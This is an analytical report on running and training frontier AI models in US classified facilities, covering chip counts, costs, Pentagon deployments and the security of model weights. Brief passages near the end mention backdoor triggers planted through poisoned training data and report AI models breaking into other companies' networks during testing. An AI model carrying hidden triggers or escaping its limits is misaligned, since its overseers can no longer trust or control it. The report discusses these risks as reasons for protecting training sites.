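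The largest is Amazon's promise to spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for government customers. Amazon says construction will begin in 2026 and will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and GovCloud regions. The budget works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, very close to Epoch's estimate for a complete data centre, so it looks large enough to pay for both buildings and chips. But Amazon hasn't said how much of the capacity will be in classified regions. If it were split equally between the three types of region, the secret and top-secret regions together would get about 870 megawatts. If most of it went to GovCloud, the shortage on classified networks could continue.

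A newer plan does specify the classification level. In late August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced that they would build "AI factories" for the US government, with 100,000 AI chips on Amazon's secure infrastructure, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. Amazon says these will handle work at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above", which presumably means secret and top secret. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 200 megawatts. The companies haven't published a delivery date or said which generation of chips they will install. For comparison, Amazon is working on a site in Saudi Arabia with up to 150,000 AI chips, including a newer version of Grace Blackwell.

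A delay that held up all 100,000 chips would cost about $2.7 million a day, based on the $27 per chip per day derived earlier from the Carnegie Endowment's estimate.

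## Can frontier models be served at secret and top-secret levels?

Frontier models can be served at secret and top-secret levels. Microsoft first ran an OpenAI model on a top-secret network in 2024, and by September 2026 US forces were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in one of their main systems for planning strikes. Supporting the Pentagon's published figure for AI agents would take a few hundred chips at most, under the assumptions below. Demand on the busiest day of the 2026 war with Iran could have required several thousand. Approved capacity would run short if agents became common across the whole department.

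### What has run, and when

A company can sign an agreement to supply a model long before anyone uses it for classified work. In between, engineers have to install the model and officials have to approve it, in either order.

In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies with no internet connection, as Fortune (2024) reported. Up to 10,000 people could in theory use it, but it still had to go through testing and accreditation, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*. Microsoft (2025) announced top-secret approval for its Azure OpenAI service eight months later, in January 2025. DISA approved the service for secret data that February, according to a later post by Microsoft (2025). In January 2026, Microsoft expanded the AI services in its secret and top-secret clouds,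 as C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) reports, but the number of people using them isn't public.

Anthropic's Claude reached the military by another route, a 2024 deal in which Amazon supplied the cloud and Palantir, a data-analysis software company, supplied the secure platform (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. DISA had approved OpenAI's models for secret data a year earlier, so approval evidently hadn't led to any publicly known military use.

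The Pentagon then lost Anthropic as a supplier in a contract dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 it gave itself six months to replace Claude. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. The agreement allows the models to run only in the cloud, not on servers in the field, and cleared OpenAI staff work alongside government personnel, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). xAI reached a similar agreement for Grok.

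In May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (which owns xAI) to use their AI products at IL6 and "IL7". Some supply models and others mainly supply the machines. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* couldn't establish which of them already had approval to operate on the classified networks, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions.

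The best evidence of routine use comes from Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence, managing targets and planning operations. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the Maven work had moved months earlier and that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said users liked the new ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. That comparison needs independent support because Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. The account of which models Maven uses, however, is specific.

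The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so Claude is unlikely to return soon.

| Model | Agreement or approval | Installed | Routine classified use |
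|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Top secret by January 2025; secret, February 2025 | Top secret, May 2024 | Number of users not public |
| Claude, through Palantir and Amazon | Late 2024 | On Amazon's top-secret cloud by January 2025 | In Maven until 2026; Pentagon use over by October 2026 |
| ChatGPT, under OpenAI's own agreement | Agreement February 2026 | Date not public | In Maven by September 2026 |
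| Grok | Agreement February 2026 | Date not public | In Maven by September 2026 |
| Models from Google, Nvidia and Reflection, under the May agreements | Agreement May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The change of supplier took the Pentagon a little over seven months, even with an order from the defense secretary and a deadline. A replacement model needs security reviews, and staff have to rebuild whatever they connected to the old one, although a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. An ordinary purchase can take longer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the path from a first call for proposals to approval on a network "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

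Use is also uneven. Every US combatant command uses Maven, but GovCIO Media quotes a Defense Intelligence Agency general as saying the government was in the "very early stages" of mature AI use. The agency was still building its own AI platform.

### The Pentagon's largest AI service is unclassified

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It has far more users than Maven, but it holds data only up to IL5, so its figures are weak evidence about classified use.

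Michael said the department had only 80,000 AI users that December and 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Michael also said the 1.5 million used AI every day, which is doubtful. In May the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per user, or one every two days, although many users joined partway through.

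New models took months to arrive even at this level. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the service on 9 February. In June, the launch was expected in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August, almost seven months after OpenAI's announcement.

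An approved model can also lack functions that commercial customers have. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox or use it to build agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, often using other software. The Pentagon says its staff have made tens of thousands of agents on the portal, so the official may have lacked access to that feature or wanted more capable agents.

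The department plans to offer models at all classification levels, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). That would add demand in the secret and top-secret regions, where each new model needs its own chips.

### What an offline model needs

Suppose an agency wants to add a new model with two trillion weights to a secret region. If each weight is stored in one byte, the model's files take up 2,000 gigabytes. These figures are hypothetical, since developers rarely publish the size of their largest models.

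Staff first bring the weights in through the gateway, once for each version of the model. At one gigabit per second, the transfer would take about four and a half hours. Staff can confirm that nobody altered the files on the way by checking that they match the developer's copy. They also have to bring in and scan the software that runs the model. The checks and approvals would probably take much longer than the transfer.

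The model then needs enough chip memory. If each chip has 180 gigabytes, 12 chips can hold the weights. This example uses 16 because the chips also need memory to keep track of each user's text while the model works on it. An older server with eight chips of that capacity could hold only 1,440 gigabytes, which is one reason the shortage of Grace Blackwell racks affects the largest models most.

Sixteen chips can serve many people at once. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to write each token (a piece of text, often part of a word), but they can use one reading for many requests. Each request therefore costs much less when the model is busy. The agency still needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and twice as many if it keeps a full copy of the model at a backup site.

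Staff also have to import every update, because the developer can't reach the model over the internet. They will want to test a new version while the old one is still running, which requires enough memory to hold both. The developer's cleared staff can help, as OpenAI's agreement provides.

The agency also has to keep secrets from users who aren't entitled to them. German describes systems that store classified documents in separate libraries and give the model only the ones the user may read. The model uses the documents to answer the question but isn't trained on them, so one copy can serve people with different access. If officials instead required separate machines for each compartment of intelligence, the agency would need at least 16 chips per compartment.

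### How many chips would the Pentagon's agents need?

At a conference in May 2026, Stanley said that the Pentagon had seen 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows" during the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. Stanley was talking about Maven but didn't say which networks the figure covered, or whether it was an average or a peak. Maven has both classified and unclassified users, so the classified total could be well below 894 million tokens a day.

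Spread over 24 hours, 894 million tokens is about 10,300 a second. The number of chips this requires depends mostly on how many tokens each chip can handle a second, which varies with the model, the chip and how quickly users want answers. This example assumes that a chip can read 5,000 tokens a second or write 500. Reading is faster because the chip can process many tokens of a document at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

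Stanley's figure might count only the text that the models wrote, or it might include the text that they read. Agents usually read far more than they write, because they work through documents, search results and their own earlier steps. If they read ten tokens for each one they write, the two interpretations give very different results:

| Step | 894 million tokens are all output | 894 million tokens include input |
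|---|---|---|
| Chips to write the output, on average | 21 | 2 |
| Add chips to read the input | 41 | 4 |
| Multiply by four for the busiest hour | 166 | 15 |
| Multiply by two for a spare site | 331 | 30 |

So the agents would need between 30 and 330 chips, or at most five Grace Blackwell racks. If the real model ran at a fifth of the assumed speed, they would need between 150 and 1,650 chips. Either way, a large cloud region could hold the chips if it had the right power and cooling.

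A Pentagon spokesperson said Maven's use reached about 20 billion tokens on one day during the war, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). This is 22 times Stanley's figure of 894 million. The two are compatible if Stanley's figure was an average, or if agents made up only a small part of Maven's use. The spokesperson didn't split the 20 billion by network, but said classified use had grown by 89% in a month and unclassified use by 38%.

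Maven had more than 50,000 users at the time, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). On the peak day they would have averaged about 400,000 tokens each. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy user of a paid commercial service, such as someone writing code, uses up to 250,000. An average that high suggests software was sending many of the requests automatically.

Older contracts allowed much less usage. The Army had a yearly allowance of 100 million tokens for one AI service, according to Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, which relays a WIRED report. That allowance would last about seven minutes at the rate of Maven's peak day.

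### Why a small deployment costs so much per request

The hypothetical model needs 16 chips whether it answers one question a day or 100,000. With a spare site, it needs 32. Those 32 chips cost $544,000 a year, or about $1,490 a day, at the commercial cost of $17,000 per chip per year derived earlier from Epoch AI's figures.

Suppose each request has 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. If 10,000 analysts each make ten requests a day, the chips cost about 1.5 cents per request. With only 100 analysts, the chips cost $1.49 per request. On a commercial service that stays busy 80% of the time, the same request uses two seconds of one chip's time and costs about 0.14 cents. The small classified service costs about 1,100 times as much per request, even though both services use the same chips at the same price.

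The minimum applies separately to each model at each classification level, because a secret region and a top-secret region can't share machines. Four models at two levels, each with a spare copy, would need 256 chips, which would cost about $4.4 million a year. That is little for the Pentagon, but a lot for an office that wants to try several models with a few dozen staff. Hiring cleared staff to run the site could cost more than the chips, so a small service makes much more sense in a region that already has cleared staff.

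Agencies can reduce this waste by sharing one copy of a model, if their contracts and security rules allow it. They can also send simple requests to a smaller model that fits on one or two chips. For work that isn't urgent, a provider can keep a model's weights in storage and load them only when someone needs them, though loading typically takes minutes. None of these options works well when users need an immediate answer from the largest models in an emergency.

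The Pentagon wants several suppliers, which raises the minimum number of chips needed. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, because another company might take the lead or a supplier might leave. Losing Claude would have been much less disruptive if ChatGPT had already been running, so the extra chips are partly insurance.

### When do chips become the limit?

Each token should become cheaper to produce as developers improve their software and chipmakers release faster chips. If these improvements kept pace with the Pentagon's use of AI, it would need the same number of chips. But they couldn't have kept pace during the war, because use grew within weeks or months, too quickly for new hardware to make much difference. Stanley told Congress that the number of users had quadrupled and daily AI data use had risen eightfold, so the average user was consuming about twice as much.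 Peak daily token use rose 45-fold, according to the spokesperson's figures.

Classified users also get the savings late, because new software and chips take longer to reach them. Users can lose much of the savings if they move to a larger model or one that works through more steps before answering.

The next table applies the same assumptions, including the allowance for busy hours and a spare site, to higher volumes. The last two rows show the results if more people used AI as heavily as Maven's average user did on the peak day. Stanley told Congress that the next question was how to extend these tools to more than three million people.

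| Tokens a day | Chips if the total includes input | Chips if it is all output |
|---|---|---|
| 894 million (the agent figure) | 30 | 330 |
| 20 billion (Maven's peak day) | 670 | 7,400 |
| 120 billion (300,000 heavy users) | 4,000 | 44,000 |
| 1.2 trillion (3 million heavy users) | 40,000 | 440,000 |

The $800 million that the administration was moving to the spy agencies would buy about 10,500 chips at commercial costs. On these assumptions, those chips could handle 28 billion to 310 billion tokens a day. The 100,000 chips that Amazon and Nvidia have promised could handle 270 billion to 3 trillion. The classified regions wouldn't have to handle all of the Pentagon's work, because much of it is unclassified. But they would have to divide their chips between secret and top-secret work, and some would go to fine-tuning and other jobs.

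Stanley described compute as a bottleneck at the May conference and said that keeping up with demand was a bigger fear than the adversary. Officials who want a larger budget have a reason to say this. But the reported shortage on the spy agencies' networks supports Stanley's account, and on the less favourable reading, Maven's peak day alone would have used most of a 10,500-chip purchase. Classified regions can already serve frontier models to tens of thousands of people, but agents could start to exhaust 10,500 chips at about 30 billion tokens a day, only 50% more than Maven's peak.

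## Can frontier models be trained in accredited facilities?

Existing classified regions could probably fine-tune a frontier model now, because fine-tuning takes a few hundred chips for about a week. Pretraining takes tens of thousands of linked chips for months. Neither the government nor its suppliers have announced an accredited AI site that large, though Amazon plans to build enough capacity for one. An agency that wants a model to learn classified material could get most of the benefit of pretraining by training an existing commercial model further, at a small fraction of the cost.

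### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read classified documents while answering a question, but did not learn from them. The new versions would store information from material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in their weights.

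The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that staff would combine a copy of a company's model with the classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the department would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

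All of this comes from one unnamed defence official. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants because both had just signed agreements with the department. It suggests that a model trained this way could answer more accurately and in more detail when a new situation resembles a past one that was never made public.

No one appears to have publicly announced that the training has begun. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies were about running AI on classified networks. The department's stated purposes, quoted in the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), were to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions, all of which a finished model can do.

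The contracts are less clear. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit. They cover deals from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies could receive military test datasets and briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis. That could mean fine-tuning on military data, or it could mean that officials test a model and tell its developer where it failed. Officials blacked out the descriptions of work that they added later, so it's unclear from the released pages which was meant.

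In September, DefenseScoop used the phrase "military-tuned" models to introduce Vincent's account of the move away from Anthropic. Such reports don't settle the question either, because a developer can tune a model for the military without classified information, for instance by training it to refuse fewer requests. Two documents that the Pentagon released to The Intercept included a request for OpenAI to provide a model that refused less, though both sides said these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

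### Why the new weights may be classified

Under the executive order that governs US classified information, anyone who restates a secret in a new form must carry over its classification. Whether a model's weights count as a restatement of its training data isn't publicly settled, but there is good reason to treat them as one, because models can reproduce text they were trained on. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of passages, word for word, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it and checking what it wrote. Passages that appear many times in the training data are the easiest to extract, and fine-tuning often goes over a small set of documents several times.

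To declare the weights unclassified, an official would have to show that no prompt could extract classified information. Testers can only show that the prompts they tried didn't extract any.

The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret. A model trained on thousands of unclassified maintenance reports might reveal which aircraft were unfit to fly, even if no single report did. So the model's weights could be classified even though all of its training data was unclassified.

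Once the weights are secret, the agency has to keep them at that level and decide who may use the model. Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was mainly concerned that some people would get information they weren't cleared to see if the whole department used one model. He considered a public leak less of a danger because the military would have separate versions.

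Systems that keep documents outside the model, like those in the previous section, avoid this. Training on the documents removes that protection, because nobody can reliably remove a document from a trained model when the next user logs in. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that the market for secure government AI infrastructure that keeps documents outside the model was probably worth about $2 billion.

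An agency could train a separate model for each group of users, but the number of groups grows quickly. Four compartments of intelligence allow 15 combinations of access (2⁴ − 1). At the 16 chips per model assumed in the previous section, 15 models would need 240 chips before any spares. A cheaper method is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each compartment. The adapters might be 1% of the size of the model. Many users could then share one copy of the original, and the software would load only the adapters that a user was cleared for. Officials would have to trust that software to keep the compartments apart, and a model running two adapters at once may not perform as well as one trained on the data from both compartments together.

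Fine-tuned models also go out of date. Emil Michael of the Pentagon told reporters in September that the leading company changes "every month", and "maybe every week", according to Vincent. An agency that changes models has to repeat the training, the tests and probably the approval for each supplier it uses.

An agency could depend less on the developers of closed models by using open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promotes this approach for US agencies, using its own Nemotron models with Palantir's software. The agency's own cleared staff could do all the fine-tuning, so no company would need to see the data. But the agency would give up whatever advantage the best closed models had at the time. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in recommending this approach because it sells the chips.

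### How much computing each kind of training needs

There is a standard estimate for the work involved in training:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For every token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weights.

The table applies this to the hypothetical two-trillion-weight model from the previous section. It assumes that each Grace Blackwell chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical speed in the number format often used for training. The costs use the commercial figure of $2.43 per GPU-hour derived earlier from Epoch AI's data.

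| Training | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 billion | 33,000 | $81,000 | 5 days on 256 chips |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | 3.3 million | $8.1 million | 14 days on 10,000 chips |
| Pretraining from scratch | 40 trillion | 133 million | $324 million | 85 days on 65,000 chips |

Ten billion tokens is about 20 million pages, a large archive for one agency, but fine-tuning on it would cost less than employing one cleared engineer for a year. The job uses 256 chips because it needs their memory. Training typically requires about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, the corrections to them and some running averages. For this model, that comes to 32,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 178 chips. Training an adapter would take far fewer chips.

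These estimates could be much too high or much too low. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would make all three jobs cheaper. Training a model to act as an agent usually means having it attempt tasks many times and rewarding the successes, which can take much more computing than training on documents once. But a fine-tuning job a hundred times larger than this one would still cost only $8.1 million.

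In continued pretraining, developers extend a finished model's pretraining with a large new body of text. This suits an agency with far more classified text than ordinary fine-tuning can absorb. Training on one trillion tokens, or two billion pages, would take only a fortieth of the computing needed to train the model from scratch.

### From weapons laboratories to gigawatt sites

The US government has run large classified computing clusters for decades, mostly to simulate nuclear weapons. The best recent example is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. It cost about $600 million, uses about 30 megawatts and links 44,544 AMD chips, each combining ordinary processors with an AI processor. The laboratory moved it to classified work in 2025.

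Livermore first had to spend about $100 million to raise the computing centre's power supply from 45 to 85 megawatts and add cooling. The government signed the contract for El Capitan in 2019, about five years before the machine was finished. Accreditation doesn't prevent a laboratory from linking tens of thousands of chips, but going from contract to classified use took Livermore longer than the useful life of many AI chips.

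El Capitan was built for physics simulations, which need more precise arithmetic than AI does. If it still reached 40% of its theoretical speed in AI training, it would take about two weeks to do as much computing as Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The two-week figure is a calculation. Livermore hasn't announced any such run, and the machine's normal work would have to stop during it.

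Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has a smaller machine, Venado, with 2,560 Nvidia AI chips. In 2025 the laboratory installed an OpenAI model on Venado and moved the machine to a classified network for the three weapons laboratories to share. Venado has more than enough memory for the fine-tuning job in the table. The three laboratories are therefore among the most likely places for early training on classified data, although their data is often about nuclear weapons and has its own access rules.

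Commercial sites are much larger. Epoch AI, which tracks them through satellite images and permits, projected in late 2025 that five US sites would each reach about one gigawatt during 2026. They included Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. El Capitan uses about 3% as much power as one of these sites would.

Amazon's $50 billion plan to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts for government customers would close much of that gap. The capacity is for "AI and supercomputing", so some of it would run simulations. Amazon says agencies will get tools for training and customising models, and a choice between Nvidia chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips. A mixture suits most customers, but a developer would normally want one type of chip for a whole pretraining run.

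Amazon has published little about the plan's progress. When it announced the plan in November 2025, it gave no locations or detailed schedule, as MeriTalk noted. In June 2026 it mentioned the expansion in a summary of its public-sector conference but reported no milestones. Construction was due to begin in 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no public report that it had started, though Amazon has security reasons to say little about classified sites.

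Amazon and Nvidia made a more specific commitment in August 2026, when they promised 100,000 classified chips. These would use about 15% of the 1.3 gigawatts if they count towards it. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes them as part of Amazon's wider expansion in 2027 and 2028. If the classified chips follow the same schedule, the first will arrive in 2027.

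The next table shows what each of these could do in a 90-day run. The secret and top-secret rows assume that Amazon splits the 1.3 gigawatts in the same proportions as JWCC orders, with 30% for secret work and 10% for top secret. Every row except El Capitan assumes Grace Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each. The last column compares the run with Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

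| Site or plan | Power (MW) | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 30 | 44,544 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |
| Amazon's plan, top-secret share | 130 | 65,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Amazon and Nvidia's 100,000 chips | 200 | 100,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 |
| Amazon's plan, secret share | 390 | 195,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| One-gigawatt commercial site | 1,000 | 500,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 8 |

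On these numbers, the top-secret share could have trained a leading model of mid-2025. However, Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If that trend continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take almost eight months on the secret share and almost two years on the top-secret share. Commercial developers would probably release several better models before the longer run finished.

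Faster chips would help commercial sites as well as the classified regions, so keeping up depends on the amount of power in one place. The government has another option for this. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, has selected the contractor Amentum for a proposed one-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The project would have about two gigawatts of its own power, from natural gas at first and nuclear energy later. It isn't clear whether any of the data centre would be accredited for classified work.

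### Why a sealed training run is harder

Power spread over several sites is less useful for pretraining than the same power at one site, because all the chips work on the same model and have to combine their updates every few seconds. Serving works well across sites, since each copy of a model handles its own requests. If Amazon divided the 130 megawatts equally between two top-secret regions, each would have 32,500 chips, and the 85-day pretraining run would take 170 days in either one.

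Joining the two regions for a single run would require a very fast connection. With two trillion weights at two bytes each, the regions would exchange 4,000 gigabytes of corrections at every step. An encrypted line at 100 gigabits a second would take more than five minutes to carry that, while the calculations for the step might take ten seconds, so the chips would be idle about 97% of the time. Thirty-two such lines would cut the exchange to ten seconds, and commercial developers train across sites with connections of this kind. With methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site works alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine results. A classified operator would need approved encryption for every line, so one large building is the simpler choice.

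Staffing could be a bigger problem. Many of the people who know how to run a frontier training job aren't US citizens, so they couldn't work inside a secret region. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but an employee who qualifies still waits about eight months on average for a first top-secret clearance.

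A company could get around part of this by doing the research outside the facility. Its full team would choose the design and test it at small scale on unclassified data, and a small cleared team would then run the finished recipe inside. This should work for fine-tuning. In a long pretraining run, though, the model can suddenly get worse, and the people best able to find the cause might not be allowed to see the logs.

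Training data would be fairly easy to import. Forty trillion tokens of text take up about 160,000 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer within a day and a half. Image and video data can be a hundred times larger, and staff would probably carry that much in on drives. Text is also safer to import than software because it doesn't run on the machines.

Bringing in software is the slow part, because engineers constantly change training code and staff have to scan each change before it enters. At commercial costs, a cluster of 65,000 chips costs about $3 million a day, even when idle. If 20 urgent fixes each stopped the run for a day of scanning, the delays would cost about $60 million, almost a fifth of the cost of the run. The operator could instead authorise a few cleared engineers to write fixes inside the boundary, which is faster but depends on having the right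 people there.

Repairs would also be frequent. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 65,000 chips would be interrupted every 47 minutes. Meta's cluster still did useful work more than 90% of the time, mainly because software saved the model's progress regularly and restarted the run automatically. That software would work just as well in a sealed region, but the operator would need more spare machines on site and couldn't simply return broken parts that might hold classified data.

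The largest expense may come from leaving the cluster idle after the run. A cluster of 65,000 chips costs about $1.1 billion a year, and the run in the first table uses it for only 85 days. If the cluster did no other work that year, the run would effectively cost the full $1.1 billion, more than three times the $324 million in that table. Commercial developers fill the remaining time with experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of models it released. Few of those experiments would take place in a classified region if the researchers worked elsewhere.

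Agencies could use some of the idle chips to serve models. On the less favourable assumptions in the previous section, Maven's busiest day during the war with Iran would have needed 7,400 chips, or 11% of this cluster. Agencies could use the rest for fine-tuning or work that isn't urgent. In a crisis, they could also pause a training run and give its chips to analysts, which might be the best argument for having such a cluster.

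### Who would pretrain in a classified region?

An agency that wants a model to learn classified material thoroughly could continue pretraining an existing model for $8 million, instead of training one from scratch on the same material for $324 million. Most of the data for training from scratch would be public text anyway, because a frontier model needs tens of trillions of tokens and no agency is likely to have that much useful text of its own. Starting from scratch might produce a slightly better result, since the model would see the classified material alongside everything else, but the difference seems very unlikely to be worth 40 times the cost.

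Agencies also worry about hidden behavior in models they didn't train. A developer's employee, or a foreign government that planted text on the internet, could have caused a model to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase. Pretraining inside an accredited facility would let the agency control the software and the staff, but it would still have to import most of the text from the internet and check it.

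Control over the supplier is a stronger motive after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A government that owned its model would not depend on a company's usage rules. But a government could get much of that independence by fine-tuning an open model, or by negotiating a contract that let it keep using a particular version. Either would be quicker than assembling a team able to compete with OpenAI or Google.

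AI companies have even less reason to pretrain their main products in classified regions. A model trained on classified data would have to stay inside. A model trained there on only unclassified data might be unclassified, but the company would still need an official's approval to move it out. No reviewer can inspect two trillion parameters and confirm that they contain no secrets, so the official might refuse, and the company's most valuable product would be stuck inside.

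Suppliers nevertheless describe training as part of what they offer. Nvidia says that public bodies will be able to "train and deploy massive models" with AWS AI Factories, dedicated AI systems that Amazon installs for a customer. Amazon says defence contractors need classified infrastructure when they "train models on sensitive operational information". Most of the demand for training is probably for fine-tuning and for smaller specialised models, such as those that recognise objects in radar images. An agency might well train these smaller models from scratch on its own data, since they can need only a few chips.

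### Protecting the weights from theft

The remaining reason to use a highly secure site is to protect the model's weights from theft, which matters even if the model was trained only on public text. A frontier model's weights take billions of dollars of research and computing to produce, and a thief who copied them could run the model without doing any of that work.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

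| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet achieve SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Its advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how software could read them.

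Accreditation and these levels overlap, since both involve guards, vetted staff and isolated networks. But an accrediting official decides whether the government will accept the risk of putting particular data on a particular system, while RAND's levels describe how strong an attack the defences should withstand. A company could in principle build an unaccredited SL5 site with carefully vetted foreign researchers, but it couldn't put secret data there. An accredited system can also fail against an insider, as happened in 2013 when Edward Snowden copied a large number of documents from the NSA.

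Weights are easier to protect from an insider than documents are, because the files are so large. If a site limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, enough for the text of many answers, sending out 2,000 gigabytes would take about six months. Such a limit wouldn't be enough for accreditation to handle classified documents, because leaking a single page can do serious damage.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. It called for new technical standards for sites that could resist the most capable foreign governments, and for agencies to make more use of classified computing. It included no budget, number of sites or deadline. The plan was needed, it said, because agencies would use AI with some of their most sensitive data, so the proposal was mainly about running models rather than training them.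 RAND's 2026 design for a highly secure data centre was also only for running models.

Others want this protection for training as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that developers would need data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases, with researchers working in SCIFs. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become decisive for military power, so the United States could lose its lead if a model were stolen. Supporters can also point out that some protections, such as checks on the supply of chips, are very hard to add after a site is built.

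Another argument for isolating training sites emerged in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, as The Intercept reports. A site with no outside connection would make that kind of escape much harder. But agents trained there would have no live internet access, so developers would need to build copies of websites and software for them to practise on.

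Sceptics reasonably object that a company can't earn money from a model that never leaves the secure facility. Commercial developers serve their models from many data centres, each of which holds a copy of the weights. Guarding the training site to SL5 would achieve little if a thief could take the weights from a less secure serving site a few weeks later. A stolen model also loses value as newer ones appear, and researchers can take many of the important ideas to another employer. The case for securing the training site is stronger for models that a developer keeps for its own use or supplies only to the government.

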